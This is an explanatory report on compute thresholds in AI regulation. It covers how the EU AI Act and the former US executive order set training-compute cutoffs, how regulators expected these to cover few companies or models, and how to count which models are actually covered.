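# Compute thresholds for AI models: how many regulators expected to cover and how many are covered

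## Compute thresholds and the duties they trigger

Some laws on artificial intelligence single out the largest models, measured by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a company whose model exceeds it takes on extra safety duties. Officials expected the threshold to cover very few companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer document from when the Act's code of practice was still in draft, describes the developers of such models as "a handful of companies" but notes that this may change. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold.

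The two figures can both be right, because one is a number of companies and the other a number of models, and a single company can train half a dozen models. But a regulator that plans for a handful of files and receives thirty has a problem, and whether that has happened depends on what has to be counted under the law. This section therefore starts with compute itself and the duties a company has once its model passes the threshold.

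### Training compute and FLOP

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the long process of feeding the network data and adjusting its parameters until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

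People often confuse this total with speed, since chip makers advertise their processors by operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the conversion for one common chip. An Nvidia A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 A100s. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at half speed 10,000 A100s would need between ten and eleven weeks.

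Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For language models there is a rule of thumb, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split their text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing an output takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

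Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. By the same formula, a model of this size crosses 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those models, P has to be the number of active parameters, because using the total makes the estimate several times too high.

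The other standard method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example in its guidelines, the European Commission takes a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Companies may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. The margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, since even 30% less would leave it at about 2.7 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 threshold. But for a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, an error of that size could put it below the threshold.

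The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute. According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, this covers pre-training (the large initial run on general data), the generation of synthetic data (material that a model produces for use in training), and fine-tuning (the further training that follows). In its guidelines, the European Commission asks companies to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic samples for its private use and keeps the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments from which only the engineers learned something do not count. Companies may also leave out the training of a "parent" model that they use to teach a smaller one.

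Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that developers fine-tune a model many times and would have to measure again each time, and that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training. They also judged the difference small. Fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the pre-training total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That last argument is weaker now, because since late 2024 developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Whether a model near the threshold exceeds it can now depend on which computation is counted.

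### Why lawmakers use compute

Compute thresholds are practical because companies can apply them early. *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, notes that training a large model takes considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so a company can know before the training ends whether its model will meet the threshold. The Llama calculation above needs only two planned numbers. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and users can't be counted until the model is released. A regulator that wants to know about a model before its release therefore has few other measures to use.

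Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. Fewer errors tend to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails where people rely on it. Heim and Koessler say that each of these links is loose, and that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. Some models trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless, and some trained with little may be dangerous. More efficient training methods also lower the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models over time.

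They still defend using compute because the better proxies are much harder to measure. Compute is easy to calculate. A company that cuts it to stay below a threshold will generally get a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular test without weakening the model much. Firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold excludes small companies and universities, at least at first. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run at 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one at 10^26 about $70 million, counting only rented chips for the final run at a price they consider optimistic. The European Commission's estimate for 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions of euros.

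They therefore argue that compute should serve only as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and that closer examination should then decide what precautions the model needs. EU law already has filters of this kind. The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, regardless of what those users do there. The argument for a filter seems right, but it assumes that the regulator has the capacity to examine every model the filter flags.

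### What the AI Act attaches to 10^25 FLOP

The Act's duties fall on providers, wherever they are based. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The model must also be general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As indicators of this, the European Commission uses a much lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute went into it.

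All providers of general-purpose models have some basic obligations, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The 10^25 FLOP threshold identifies a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish directly, the article presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Unlike the definition, the threshold does not change automatically as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can amend it by secondary legislation, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*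 describes it as under review. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left it at 10^25.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The second condition matters more in practice because the Commission, according to its guidelines, expects providers to estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the two weeks would therefore start around the time of that estimate, months before release. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during training and afterwards, in case later work takes the model over.

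When it notifies the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite the compute, for example because test results place it well behind the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the Commission treats these as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is notified of the decision.

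The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of users, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months. Crossing the compute threshold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the classification. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

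The extra duties are set out in *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The model and the hardware it runs on must be protected against attack. Signing the voluntary code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that prefers its own methods must show the Commission that they are adequate. The European Commission allows the open-source exemptions only for models without systemic risk, so releasing the model as open source does not exempt the provider from these duties.

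### When the duties apply

These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Instead, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce risks.

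The enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The AI Office says it still prefers discussion and will use these powers when discussion is not enough.

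The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and to every other model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The length of that list therefore doesn't show how many notifications were due in August 2025.

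### The American threshold

The United States set a compute threshold before the EU did, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies that were training or planning to train a model above these thresholds had to tell the government about the training, report how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of their adversarial tests. Unlike the AI Act, the order did not require companies to reduce the risks they found.

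By July 2024, several models had probably crossed 10^25 operations, but Heim and Koessler found none that a company had officially reported above 10^26. They interpreted the American threshold as meant for future models. President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duties.

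## Establish what officials expected

Officials in Brussels and Washington put little on record about how many companies or models their thresholds would cover, and most of their statements, which date from December 2023 to July 2025, give no number. The meaning of each statement depends on who made it, whether it counts companies or models, and whether it refers to that time or a later one. For example, an official who wrote in 2023 that two models were above the threshold was not predicting how many would be above it in 2026.

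### December 2023: two models

EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The European Commission defended the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a question-and-answer document that survives in a copy dated 11 December. The Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and "likely" Google DeepMind's Gemini.

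That is a count of two models, GPT-4 and, less certainly, Gemini. Google had announced Gemini less than a week earlier and had not published its training compute, which probably explains the word "likely". OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4 either, so even the claim about GPT-4 must have rested on an estimate.

The officials argued that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, that such models could pose systemic risks, and that extra duties for their providers were therefore reasonable. They added that the threshold could move up or down as methods for measuring capabilities improved, or as developers needed more or less compute for a given level of performance. They did not say that they wanted it to cover two models, or any other number. The document describes the market in December 2023 and contains no forecast.

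Deutsch (2023) had already made a similar claim in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, a Bloomberg report of 9 December. She wrote that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the threshold. She attributed this to "experts", so it is not evidence of what officials expected, although it is easy to mistake for an official position. She also gave the threshold as a number of operations per second. Taken literally, that would require about ten billion Nvidia H100 chips, at the peak speed the Commission assumes for that chip.

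Deutsch reported that Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state, said the French company Mistral AI would probably not have to meet the requirements for general-purpose models for the time being, because it was still in the research and development phase. Her reason concerned whether the company had a product on the market rather than how much compute it used, and a database of training runs may not record that.

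The Commission also held a press briefing on Monday 11 December. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relied on TechCrunch, which attended, the Commission's representatives said they had chosen the criterion to cover the important generative models. They apparently did not discuss which existing models met it. They said that developers were best placed to judge that, and that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind.

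The briefing seems inconsistent with a Commission document from the same week that names two models. The representatives may have wanted to avoid anything that sounded like a legal finding against OpenAI or Google before the law existed. The document is better evidence of what the Commission thought the threshold covered, though the briefing, known only second-hand, is evidence of the threshold's purpose.

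### November 2024: a handful of companies

In its next statement, the European Commission switched to counting companies, writing that a handful were currently developing models with systemic risk and that this might change over time. The statement appeared in the version of the Commission's questions and answers that followed the first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published that draft on 14 November 2024 and a set of questions and answers on 20 November, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

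By then several models had probably crossed 10^25 FLOP, so a list of names would have been longer than in December 2023 and would have needed constant revision. Counting companies kept the number small without specifying the number of models.

The European Commission kept both the phrase and the caveat in a later version, written after the third draft of the code in spring 2025. The earlier version said that the Act "initially" lays down the threshold of 10^25, and the later one omits "initially". Little can be concluded from this, since both versions say that the Commission may change the figure or add further thresholds. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

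In both versions, the purpose of such a change is to keep the threshold limited to the most advanced models. The expectation of a small number therefore rested partly on policy, because officials expected few companies at the frontier and intended to keep the threshold near it. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 while the most advanced models move far beyond it, the number of companies above it can grow even if the number at the frontier stays the same.

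### The assumption behind the code of practice

The code's drafters needed a more definite estimate of how many companies it would cover, because that number affected how demanding its commitments could reasonably be. They were independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office had selected them and gave them legal and organisational support, but they did not speak for it.

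The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was open for comments until 15 January 2025, is based on the assumption that there would be only a small number of models with systemic risk and a small number of providers. Unlike the questions and answers, this assumption concerns the future, and it covers both models and providers. It is the closest thing in the European record to a prediction that there would be few models.

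The chairs also said that if they were wrong, future drafts might need significant changes, such as a more detailed system of tiers focused on the models with the largest or most severe risks. A single set of commitments can work for a few large developers with similar models, but if it covered dozens of providers of very different sizes, it could be too demanding for some and too lenient for others.

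Well before anyone had to comply, the chairs were already considering that the number of providers could grow, because many organisations modify existing models and some of them could become providers themselves. They therefore wanted such a company's duties to extend only to its modification.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), described the chapter on safety and security as relevant only to "a limited number of providers of the most advanced models". This again refers to companies, and it is vaguer than "a handful" because it could mean twenty.

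The only range comes from the chairs and vice-chairs of that chapter. In a statement published the same day, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for systemic risk. They said they had made this clear repeatedly, in public and directly to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, reproduces the full statement on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

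The AI Office therefore knew about the figure of 5 to 15, but that does not make it the Office's own estimate, and people who cite it as one overstate its authority.

The chairs based their range of 5 to 15 providers on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which depends on capabilities, rather than on the number of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP. They warned that the threshold might soon capture more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot show that their range was wrong, though it can show the mismatch they warned about between the threshold and the definition.

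### The American estimate: zero to 15 companies

The United States produced a firmer number, though for its higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 made the Commerce Department responsible for collecting the companies' reports. The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys the industries that supply the armed forces.

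BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models that the order covered. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to provide information relevant to national defence. Answers given under the act are confidential, so outsiders could not use the survey to check how many companies were close to the threshold.

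On 11 September 2024, the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official gazette, published a BIS proposal for regular reporting. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds at the time, and that all of them were well-resourced technology companies.

The range looks strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months before, but BIS probably didn't need a more precise one. The estimate appears in the part of the document that considers whether the rule would burden small businesses, as American agencies have to do for new rules. BIS gave it to show that the rule would not burden them, and for that it only needed to establish that the companies were few and large.

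The estimate also covers more than models. A company would have had to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but also if it acquired, developed or came to possess a sufficiently large computing cluster. BIS defined such a cluster as one with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. This second figure really is a speed. At the Commission's peak figure for an H100, it corresponds to

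10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

A cluster of exactly that size could complete 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or just over three weeks at half speed.

A company could therefore be among the 15 without having trained any model above the threshold. There may have been several such companies, since BIS also described 10^26 in its Federal Register notice as higher than all or virtually all models then in use. For this, BIS cited an April 2024 survey of large models by Epoch AI, whose list people now compare with official expectations, so the regulator's expectation and the outside count were not fully independent.

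BIS expected more companies to fall under the rule as the technology advanced over the next few years, but it did not estimate how many. It also noted that the Commerce Secretary would update the thresholds, which might limit the increase. The Commission's position was similar, though it did not say outright that it expected the number to rise.

The American range of 0 to 15 and the European range of 5 to 15 describe different groups. BIS counted only people and companies in the United States or organised under its laws, including their foreign branches. The AI Act covers developers from any country, but only if their model is on the EU market. The American rule would have applied even to models that were never released. For example, a Chinese company that sold its model in Europe could appear only in the European figure, and an American company with a large computing cluster but no model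 of its own could appear only in the American one.

### The reports BIS wanted

Under the proposed system, companies would have emailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing any relevant activity planned for the following six months. BIS would have replied with questions about training, security and the results of safety tests, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to any request for clarification.

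A company that reported an activity would have had to write to BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. A company with one large training run and no further plans would have sent eight emails over nearly two years. The number of companies writing to BIS could therefore exceed the number with current activity above the thresholds.

With 15 companies, the American quarterly calendar would have produced at most 60 routine emails a year, not counting any questions and answers. A company that decided on a training run on 16 April could have waited until 15 July to report it, whereas the AI Act sets a two-week deadline for notifications. A company with five such runs could have listed them all in one email, so the number of companies would have been a fairly good guide to the number of routine messages. It is a poor guide in Europe, where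 the duty to notify applies to each model.

BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If all 15 companies were new respondents, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. With five, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year. BIS did not publish the number of companies it used in the calculation, but it must have assumed at least one.

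### How the federal measures ended

BIS took comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The January 2024 survey was the only one, and the quarterly reports never started. No company ever had to report under the rule, so nobody can say whether zero to 15 was a good estimate of how many would have.

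In its last days, the Biden administration also used a threshold of 10^26 operations in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls issued in January 2025. Among other things, the framework would have required licences to export the parameters of certain models trained above that threshold, except models whose parameters were openly published. Its reach depended on where a company wanted to send a model, so the BIS estimate for the reporting rule does not apply to it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

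### The statements side by side

The table lists the statements by date. It includes those from Deutsch's experts and the chairs of the code, who were not officials, because later writers can easily mistake their figures for official ones.

| Date | Who was speaking | Expected coverage | Companies or models | Present or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | Unnamed experts, in Deutsch | GPT-4 only | Models | Present |
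| 11 December 2023 | Commission representatives at a briefing, in Techzine | Important generative models, no number | Models | Purpose of the threshold |
| 11 December 2023 (date of copy) | European Commission, questions and answers | GPT-4 and probably Gemini | Models | Present |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS, in the Federal Register | 0 to 15, above the model or cluster thresholds | Companies | Present, with an increase expected |
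| November 2024 | European Commission, questions and answers | "A handful" | Companies | Present, may change |
| Before 15 January 2025 | Chairs of the code, in the second draft from the European Commission | A small number of each | Both | Forecast, as a drafting assumption |
| Spring 2025 | European Commission, questions and answers | "A handful" | Companies | Present, may change |
| 10 July 2025 | European Commission, press release | "A limited number" | Companies | Present |
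| 10 July 2025 | Chairs of the safety chapter, on the Future of Life Institute page | About 5 to 15 | Companies | Forecast, as a drafting assumption |

Each of these needs its own comparison. Checking the Commission's statement of December 2023 requires a list of the models that were above 10^25 FLOP in that month, including any that researchers identified only later. For November 2024, the right figure is the number of companies with such models at that date. A total of all models up to mid-2025, such as Epoch AI's 33, is directly relevant to only one row, the drafters' assumption that there would be a small number of models. Even for that row, the total needs adjusting, because the drafters meant models that the law covers.

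In practice people quote these statements from memory or from summaries, and often leave out what was being counted. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI* said the first draft of the code assumed small numbers of models with systemic risk. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* did the same and attributed the assumption to the AI Office. If the first draft had the same wording as the second, both law firms left out the providers, and RPC also presented the view of independent experts as the regulator's. Both summaries are reasonable advice for a client who wants to know whether the code applies, but they are unreliable evidence of what officials expected.

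Even the chairs switched between counting providers and counting models. In their July 2025 statement, they gave their own assumption as 5 to 15 providers, and a few lines later wrote that the threshold had applied to "a handful of models" when the Act passed. A hasty reader could conclude that the drafters had expected 5 to 15 models.

In November 2024, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies currently develop the models with systemic risk and that this may change. Successive paraphrases could distort this statement. One writer might drop "currently" and the remark about change. Another, remembering that the threshold applies to models, might write that it covers a handful of models. A third, looking for the rule's purpose, might write that the EU meant it to cover only a handful. The Commission's description of the companies in one month would then read as a prediction about all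 models at any time, and a list of 33 models would seem to refute it.

Suppose the handful was five companies, and each trained three models above the threshold every year. After two years there would be 30 models, all from the same five companies. The Commission's sentence would still be true, but the shortened version would be wrong by a factor of six.

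## Decide what counts as one covered model

Whether five companies have 30 models or far fewer depends on what counts as one model. A company can turn a single large training run into a chatbot, a slower version that reasons through problems step by step, and a version for programmers. Its product list would show three names, but under the European Commission's rules they would normally count as one model. A model above 10^25 FLOP must also meet the AI Act's other conditions to be covered, so some models above the threshold are not covered.

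### One model for each large pre-training run

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

The Commission chose this broad definition because it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Providers merge the parameters of several models, store parameters with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and use large models to train small ones. The Act requires documentation for each model and, above the threshold, a risk assessment, so the definition also determines how often a provider must do this work.

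Under the Commission's draft of April 2025, a provider that modified its own model with more than a third of the original compute would have created a distinct model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final text dropped this. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, concludes that a provider's later work on its own model never produces a new one. Articles from spring 2025 that explain the one-third rule are therefore out of date on this point.

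Another large pre-training run does produce a new model, as Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) points out, but the boundary is still vague. A provider that trains a year-old model on another ten trillion tokens of general text could call this either further development of the old model or a new pre-training run. That choice changes both the number of covered models and, as shown below, the deadline.

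Epoch AI uses nearly the same unit in its 2025 forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* The forecast counts each model that involves a new training run above the threshold, and does not count training after pre-training separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier V3 further, so V3 and R1 count as one model. Epoch AI adopted this rule partly because such variants are numerous and hard to track. It acknowledges that some of them may be significant in their own right, and that some policy frameworks may count every version a company deploys.

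Epoch AI states this rule for its forecast of "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used or otherwise important. Before relying on its mid-2025 list of 33 models above the EU threshold, a reader should check whether any two entries come from the same pre-training run.

### Which compute belongs to the model

If everything done to a model after pre-training counts as part of the same model, the compute used for it counts toward that model's total. For example, a model might finish pre-training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. A year after release, the provider uses another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has to notify the European Commission even though it hasn't trained a new model.

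This goes somewhat further than Recital 111, which mentions only work done before deployment. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Epoch AI's forecast could miss such a model, because its rule depends on whether a training run exceeds the threshold.

Merged models can also cross the threshold without any large new training run. If a provider combines the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission adds the two figures. The merged model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold, even though neither original model was.

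The compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is not publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Two providers could therefore train identical models on identical synthetic text and report different totals because only one had published the text. Providers may also leave out the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can see few of these details, so their estimates can differ from a provider's figure without either being wrong.

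### When another company changes the model

A company can download an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B and train it further. The European Commission counts the result as that company's own model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission checks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute, a test it dropped for original providers.

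Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. To meet the test, a company would have to use more compute on the modification than the AI Act's threshold for a whole model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

Many providers do not publish their training compute, and a company that modifies such a model may be unable to estimate it. In that case, if the original is a model with systemic risk, the test becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly a quarter of the figure for Llama. A company could therefore become a provider after a modest modification of a model whose training compute it cannot estimate, but not after a much larger modification of Llama.

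If the original model has systemic risk and the modification passes the test, the modified model also has systemic risk. The company that modified it must notify the Commission, and the count goes up by one. A tracker that excludes all later training would miss this increase.

The European Commission says in its published answers that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it presents the one-third test as decisive. Its guidelines call the test only an indicative criterion. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the compute quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities. The test is still the only practical choice for counting, because nobody can assess every modified model on the internet for significant change.

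It can also be unclear who made the modification. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its parameters. The Commission decides these cases individually, and control over the parameters may be an important factor.

### What the American order left open

Executive Order 14110 applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether this included fine-tuning. Writing while the order was still in force, they worried that a developer could fine-tune a model just below the threshold to improve it, instead of training a larger one from scratch.

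They concluded that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial training compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the initial training compute. Suppose a company spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25, or about 17% as much, on fine-tuning. Under their proposal, the model would be over the American threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler preferred, the company would have nothing to report.

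California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set a fixed threshold instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That is 30% of the compute used to train a model with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, it is only 6%, whereas the EU test would require about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. As models grow, more modifications would count as separate models under a fixed threshold, but not under the EU's fraction.

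### From above the threshold to covered

Once the counter has a list of distinct models above 10^25 FLOP, each of them still has to meet the Act's other conditions.

Nearly every language model of this size qualifies as general-purpose. A model built only to forecast the weather or play chess does not, however large it is. The European Commission also excludes a model that can only generate music, even if the music includes sung lyrics. It considers image and video generators narrower than language models but still flexible enough to qualify, so a list restricted to language models could leave out a covered model.

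**The EU market.** A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It can supply the model through a download, an online service, an app or a copy on a customer's own computers.

A model from a provider outside Europe can count as covered even if the provider doesn't sell it there. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a Japanese company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Germany. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market, and the Chinese developer is the provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Japanese company would be the provider instead, but the model would still be covered.

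Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published after the July 2026 amendments, still gives August 2027 as the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. The European Commission applies this deadline to the whole life of such a model, so it can also cover a new version released in 2026 if that version comes from the same pre-training run. Clifford Chance reaches the same conclusion more tentatively and warns that the guidelines leave some questions about modified older models open.

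There was no such delay for models not yet on the market on 2 August 2025. If a provider had trained, was training or was planning such a model for later release in the Union, the Commission expected a notification within two weeks, by 16 August 2025.

A count of covered models therefore needs a date. In October 2026, the older models are above the threshold, but their providers still have about ten months to comply. These models are best listed in a separate column, because leaving them out understates the regulator's future workload, and counting them with the other models overstates what providers already have to do.

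A model no longer counts as covered if its provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk under Article 52, most likely by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption now than it would have had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, with more than eight times the compute of such a model, appeared in February 2025.

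If the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Since the Commission keeps the information it receives confidential, anyone counting from outside should include these models unless the Commission announces that it has accepted the provider's arguments.

### One company, three releases

Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

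6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

It releases this base model in the EU in March 2025. It then spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning to make a reasoning version, which it releases in November 2025. The total for the two is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Its third release, in 2026, is a small model with 20 billion parameters. The company has the base model write ten trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private and trains the small model on it from scratch. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

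2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The small model's total is therefore 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold. This excludes the 1.8 × 10^25 used to train the base model, because providers may leave out the training of a parent model.

The table shows how many models above 10^25 FLOP this example contains under different rules. In the last row, a second company makes the reasoning version instead.

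| Counting rule | Base model | Reasoning version | Small model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release counts separately | Above | Above | Below | 2 |
| Epoch AI's rule | Above | Same model as the base | Below | 1 |
| European Commission's guidelines | Above | Same model as the base | Below | 1 |
| The same guidelines, with a second company making the reasoning version | Above | New model | Below | 2 |

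The reinforcement learning used 39% of the base model's compute, so under the Commission's April 2025 draft the reasoning version would have been a second model no matter who made it. Under the final text, it is a second model only if another company makes it.

It is unclear whether the small model counts as a separate model. The table lists it as separate because the company trained it from scratch on a large amount of data. But the Commission says distillation, the use of one model to teach another, is one of the techniques that make it hard to tell models apart, and that later development is part of the original model. If the small model is part of the base model, the total is still one, but the company must include the small model when assessing systemic risks.

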